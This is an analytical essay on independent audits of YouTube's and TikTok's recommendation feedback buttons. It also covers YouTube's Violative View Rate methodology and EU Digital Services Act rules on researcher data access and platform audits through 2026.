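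Her first point has some force, because it means Mozilla tested the buttons against a purpose that YouTube had not given them. It also supports one of the report's complaints. Ricks and McCrosky wanted YouTube to explain beside each button what it would do, and suggested wording for "Don't recommend channel" that warned that videos from similar channels might still appear. They also wanted people to be able to block topics and keywords, which YouTube says it deliberately avoids. That disagreement is about what a recommender system should offer, so measuring the existing buttons can't settle it.

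The use of volunteers matters less here than in the first study, since Mozilla compared volunteers with other volunteers. YouTube's surveys do not refute the findings, because a person can be happy with most of their homepage and still be unable to remove one subject from it.

### A sock-puppet audit with different results

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) tested the same controls in August 2022, two months after Mozilla stopped collecting data, and found some of them very effective. Their study, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used 140 automated accounts, of which 139 finished. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the American political left or the American political right. It then repeated a single action 40 times to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations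 on the homepage and beside a video before the account watched the 40 videos, after it watched them, and after the 40 actions.

"Not interested" was the most effective action on the homepage, reducing the topic's share of recommendations by 88% on average. Among the accounts that watched antitheist videos, for example, the share fell from 42% to 2%. Deleting videos from the history cut the share by 77%, and "Don't recommend channel" cut it by 49%. The share rose by 32% for accounts that only refreshed the page. None of the actions had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a video.

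"Don't recommend channel" performed about as well as in Mozilla's experiment, but "Not interested" came last in that experiment and first in this one. The number of clicks may explain much of the difference. A single click on "Don't recommend channel" covers everything a channel publishes, so it can have a large effect at once. A single click on "Not interested" is weak evidence about a person's taste, but 40 in a row on the same topic are strong evidence. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each over several months, and not necessarily on one subject.

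Deletion may have worked better for a similar reason. An account that deletes 40 videos after watching 40 has erased nearly all the evidence of its interest, whereas one of Mozilla's volunteers might have removed a single video from a history of thousands.

The automated accounts also stopped watching videos on the topic once Liu and colleagues began trying to remove it from their recommendations, and the team checked the results immediately, whereas Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube as they pleased. Mozilla's overall rates also included the sidebar, where both teams found the controls less effective.

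Liu and colleagues praise the realism of Mozilla's experiment, but point out that it could not isolate a button's effect on a particular topic. Their own experiment could, but it was small. Each result for one action and one topic comes from five accounts with ten recommendations each, so a fall from 42% to 2% means about 20 videos disappeared. They also tested only political and religious topics. Their results suggest that a determined user can clear a topic from the homepage, while Mozilla's better reflect what happens when people use the buttons occasionally.

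They also complicate YouTube's reply. Repeated use of "Not interested" removed videos from channels that the accounts had never clicked on, as well as from those they had. With enough clicks, the button came close to filtering out topics, even though YouTube may not intend it to.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and weighted the answers to match the age and sex of YouTube's adult users in the US. About 94% knew of the "Dislike" button, but only 56% knew of "Not interested" and 35% of "Don't recommend channel". Among people who had received unwanted recommendations, over 80% of those who knew of "Not interested" had used it, and the same was true of "Don't recommend channel".

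### What happens when people start watching again

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a more recent audit of TikTok, directly tested the effect of later viewing. The researchers ran the mobile app on simulated Android phones and trained accounts with interests in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts, which TikTok treated the same way as the originals. Like Mozilla's placebo group, the copies let researchers see what would have happened if a user had acted differently. But the copies started from the same history as the originals, while Mozilla's groups were similar only on average.

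For the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, while others watched the videos on their topic and then marked them "Not Interested". Both approaches reduced recommendations on the topic, and "Not Interested" usually reduced them more, even though those copies had watched the videos first.

Kaplan and colleagues then had half the copies start watching the topic again, without giving any more negative feedback. In many cases the topic came back and dominated the feed, more often for cooking and fitness than for sports betting. TikTok and YouTube have different systems, so this doesn't prove what happened to Mozilla's volunteers. But if YouTube responds similarly, someone who rejects a video and later watches a few like it could undo much of the effect of rejecting it.

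## Can a platform's own disclosures replace independent research?

YouTube answered both Mozilla studies partly with its own evidence, such as surveys in which users said they were satisfied. In a 2022 blog post about the second study, Mozilla explained why it did not want to rely on such evidence, writing that crowdsourced research helps to "ensure platforms aren't left to mark their own homework". Thoughtworks ran a nearly identical post, with a disclaimer that the opinions were the author's. McCrosky worked with both organisations and may have written it, but neither version names its author, so it is safer to credit the phrase to the project.

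The post notes that Google runs many thousands of experiments on its users each year, but argues that YouTube will always experiment in its own interests, leaving risks to the public unexamined. The 2021 report adds that YouTube chooses what to publish and defines the terms, and that outsiders can hardly check the results. If this is true, favorable findings from YouTube are weak evidence, because the company could have chosen the question and definitions that produced them.

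The point about interests is the weakest part of the argument. A company can learn the truth from an experiment it runs for profit, and YouTube has commercial reasons to find out what annoys its users. Which results the public gets to see matters more. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) note in *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* that platforms do not usually announce their experiments, though some results appear in conference papers or leaks.

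Before the 2020 American election, for example, Facebook made dozens of emergency changes to its news feed to slow the spread of inflammatory and misleading posts, according to Szymielewicz's *Reclaiming the Algorithm*. Outsiders still know very little about what Facebook changed or what effect it had. In April 2021 Senator Chris Coons asked YouTube to commit to publishing how often it recommends each video, and its representative declined to.

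### How YouTube estimates rule-breaking

YouTube's Violative View Rate estimates the share of views that go to videos breaking the platform's Community Guidelines. It is a good test of the argument because YouTube has explained in some detail how it works. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* gives the rate for each quarter, excluding spam.

The fullest description comes from the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett, whom Google paid to review the method. According to *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), software first scores each video from 0 to 1, with higher scores for videos more likely to break the rules. YouTube sorts views into four groups by score, plus a fifth for videos without one, such as very recent uploads. It then draws views at random from each group, and trained reviewers judge the videos. Finally, YouTube combines the five results, weighting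 each by the group's share of all views.

The groups let YouTube check more of the risky views without distorting the total. Barnett illustrated this with an invented population in which 0.2% of views break the rules. The table converts his percentages into numbers of views.

| Group | Views out of 10,000 | Views that break the rules | Views sampled, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 8,000 | 4 | 2,098 |
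| Low risk | 1,000 | 5 | 828 |
| Middle risk | 500 | 5 | 584 |
| High risk | 100 | 5 | 256 |
| No score | 400 | 1 | 234 |

High-risk views are 1% of the population but 6.4% of the sample. With this design, the estimate for a single day has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample of 4,000 views would give about 0.071. YouTube repeats the sampling every day and adjusts the sample sizes to the violation rates of the previous 90 days. Averaging a quarter's daily estimates reduces the margin of error to about 0.01 percentage points.

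### What Barnett checked

Barnett called the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". He looked for ways to improve it and found little to gain. For example, splitting the four scored groups into eight reduced the standard deviation by only 4%.

The limits of the review are a bigger problem here than Google's money. Barnett read internal documents and questioned YouTube's staff, but he had no access to the underlying data or code. He did not evaluate the scoring software or the quality of the reviewers' decisions. He thought reviewers' mistakes were probably uncommon, since YouTube tests its reviewers and lets them consult more experienced colleagues, but he had only the company's account of this.

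Those decisions matter a great deal because violations are so rare. If reviewers wrongly marked one acceptable view in 1,000 as a violation, the rate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points. That is ten times the margin of error, which covers only chance variation in which views were sampled.

Barnett's conclusion also misstates the rate as about 0.01%, or one view in 10,000, while his table shows between 0.17% and 0.20% for the quarters he reviewed. The mistake does not affect his assessment of the sampling, but someone who reads only the conclusion would think violations were almost twenty times rarer than YouTube estimated.

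When YouTube first released the rate in 2021, the journalist Daisuke Wakabayashi pointed out that it depends on YouTube's own decisions about which videos break its rules. If YouTube judges fewer videos to be violations, the rate can fall without any change in what people watch. No independent auditor had checked the data, although YouTube did not rule out an audit. YouTube counts a view even if the person stopped before the objectionable part, so the measure is strict in that respect.

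The published figures fell from 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024. Much of the later decline came between the second and third quarters of 2021, when the rate dropped from 0.19–0.21% to 0.09–0.11%. Google says it keeps improving its method and that the rate will rise if the rules expand to cover new kinds of content. An outsider cannot tell from the figures alone whether YouTube got better at removing videos that summer or changed how it counted them.

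### What the rate leaves out

The rate treats all views alike, whether or not a recommendation led to them, so it is of little use for judging the recommender system. It also excludes borderline content, which is a large omission because YouTube's main policy for such content is to recommend it less.

A single worldwide figure can also hide large differences between languages. Suppose that 90% of views are in languages where 0.08% of views are of videos that break the rules, and the other 10% are in languages where 1% are. The overall rate would be about 0.17%, close to what YouTube reported in early 2021, even though the rate in the second group would be more than twelve times as high. Mozilla's finding that regret rates were higher outside English-speaking countries gives some reason to suspect such a difference, but YouTube's figure can't be used to check whether it exists.

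YouTube also declined to disclose the total number of views the offending videos had received, arguing that a percentage better shows the size of the problem relative to the whole platform. That is reasonable, but the total matters too, since a small percentage can represent a very large number of views.

### Whether the two rates support each other

Despite these gaps, Mozilla compared its own findings with the Violative View Rate in its 2021 report. It wrote that its regret rate for recommendations, 13.9 per 10,000, was "not in excess of" YouTube's figure of about 17, and that this added "some support" to the validity of its concept of regret.

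The comparison gives very little support. People can regret a video that breaks no rules, and most of the reported videos seemed to break none, so the regret rate could have been well above 17 and still been correct. It could also have been below 17 if volunteers had clicked the button at random but rarely.

The two figures are harder to reconcile when only rule-breaking videos are counted. The volunteers watched roughly two to three million videos during the study. At YouTube's rate, between 3,400 and 5,100 of those views would have been of videos that broke the rules. Yet volunteers filed only 3,362 reports of any kind, and based on the research assistants' judgements, about 410 of these concerned videos unfit to host or recommend. The volunteers may have come across fewer violations than other users, or left most of them unreported. The assistants may also have been more lenient than YouTube's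 reviewers.

A proper check would apply the same rules to the same views. YouTube could give outside reviewers a random selection of the videos it sampled, along with its rulings, to judge again. Researchers could also sample what volunteers watched, if an extension recorded it. At a rate of 17 per 10,000, they would need to judge about 6,000 views to find ten violations.

### The case for relying on platforms

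For some questions, YouTube has better data than any outsider could collect. It can sample from all views, on every device and in every language, and its reviewers judge hundreds of thousands of views each quarter. A crowdsourced audit is unlikely to produce a more precise estimate of how often people watch videos that YouTube considers violations of its rules.

Sharing data can also harm users. Between 2010 and 2015, Facebook let app developers collect the profiles of a user's friends without the friends' consent. Platforms have cited privacy as a reason for caution since the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Stray and colleagues accept that privacy, trade secrets and security are legitimate concerns, and that publishing a recommender system's code might help people manipulate it. But they think much of the resistance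 is meant to avoid embarrassment.

Publishing a violation rate for each major language would identify nobody, so YouTube could not cite privacy as a reason to withhold it, as it could for individual viewing histories.

Outside studies make mistakes as well, and companies often dismiss them for using incomplete data. Stray and colleagues reply that this criticism is often correct, and that greater transparency would solve the problem. Platforms' data can be incomplete too. Facebook gave academics a large dataset about web links on its site, but it turned out to omit roughly half of the company's American users.

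Mozilla concedes that extensions are no substitute for real transparency, and in its 2021 report it treats the study's limitations as a reason for YouTube to share data. Hacohen (2023), in *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing*, suggests combining platforms' disclosures with users' data. For example, auditors could compare a platform's official policy on removing content with users' records of what it actually removed. Even an unrepresentative group of volunteers could expose a false statement this way.

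### What the reports ask for

In its 2021 report, Mozilla said researchers who follow data-protection and security rules should be able to test recommender systems, inspect their source code and training data, and learn which measures the systems are designed to maximise. It also asked YouTube to define borderline content and publish how often it recommends such videos, with separate figures for each country and language.

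By the time of the 2022 report, YouTube had announced a data interface for researchers. To Mozilla, it seemed to offer the same data as the public interface but let researchers request more of it. It would have saved Mozilla time collecting video descriptions, but it lacked the data the experiment mainly needed, such as which videos YouTube had recommended to each person. Only researchers at accredited academic institutions could apply, which excluded Mozilla and journalists.

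The 2022 report also calls for tools that simulate how recommendations change when a user behaves differently. With such a tool, researchers could test a feedback button without recruiting thousands of volunteers. They would still need some records from real users, though, to check that the simulation matched the real system.

Both reports call for laws to protect researchers who collect data without a platform's permission. Mozilla's proposals would cover data donation, scraping and sock-puppet audits, and would stop platforms from blocking research tools or limiting their requests. Researchers would still have to respect privacy law and research ethics. The 2022 report cites New York University's Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising with data from volunteers and lost its access to Facebook data. Legal protection is the most important of the demands for an audit like Mozilla's,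 because a platform that can shut down an extension can decide which outside studies get finished.

### What the DSA provides

The DSA meets some of these demands. Article 40 lets vetted researchers request internal data to study "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children. Stieffatre reports in *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* that a national regulator, rather than the platform alone, sets the technical, legal and organisational arrangements for access.

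However, access to a platform's data does not include permission to experiment. With YouTube's internal records, a researcher could count the similar videos that followed each click on "Not interested", but could not assign the buttons at random as Mozilla did. Article 40 also requires platforms to give eligible researchers access to public data, but a person's YouTube homepage is not public, so the rule offers no obvious protection to an extension like RegretsReporter.

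Article 37 requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits every year at their own expense, which gives auditors who want to keep a client a reason to be lenient. Hacohen objects that outside audits cannot remove the conflict of interest while the platform controls the underlying information. He warns that they may even give a platform an undeserved seal of approval.

Auditors do sometimes rule against the companies that pay them. According to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row and rejected the company's reasons for not checking every visitor's age. The rating alone has not led Pornhub to introduce these checks. The DSA relies on the European Commission to follow up. The Commission can order changes and fine a company up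 to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*.

### Access and enforcement in late 2026

In December 2025 the Commission found X, formerly Twitter, in breach of the DSA, partly for restricting researchers' access to public data. It fined X €120 million for this and other violations, according to Reuters' *EU accepts action plan by Elon Musk's X to become more transparent*.

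In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply, as it announced in *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X promised eligible researchers free access to public data and said it would stop prohibiting them from scraping. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, partly because of weaknesses in how X proposed to audit the changes. The Commission accepted the plan anyway and clarified several points for X to follow. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an external audit.

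On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk had remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest the finding. If it stands, it will be a clear case of a platform reporting on its own risks for years without properly examining a serious one.

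Regulators have also begun to intervene in recommender systems, which creates a new need for outside research. Euronews reported in *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) that the EU told TikTok in November 2026 to change its "For You" feed because of a "rabbit hole effect". In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to establish independently whether new safety measures work. She notes that X withdrew its free research interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying public posts, in 2024.

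The DSA's replacements for these tools are audits and access for researchers. Szymielewicz describes both as "in their infancy" and says that neither yet works well enough to evaluate the design of recommender systems.

### Platform experiments with an outside auditor

Many platforms already withhold design changes from a "holdout" group of accounts and compare that group with everyone else. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms run such experiments continuously, for at least 12 months at a time, and publish the combined results. An independent third party would audit them.

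Publishing the result of every experiment a platform runs would give the public evidence that no browser extension can collect. A platform can follow a random sample of all its users, on every device, for long enough to see whether a change that increases viewing in the first week makes people less satisfied a year later. It would also be harder for the platform to release only flattering results.

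The platform would still choose what to measure unless somebody else set the requirements. The institute therefore also wants platforms to disclose how they measure long-term value to users, and to report the total harm to groups at particular risk. A holdout experiment could not show all of that harm, because it compares one version of a recommender system with another. If both versions kept recommending videos that people had rejected, the experiment would show no difference between their users.
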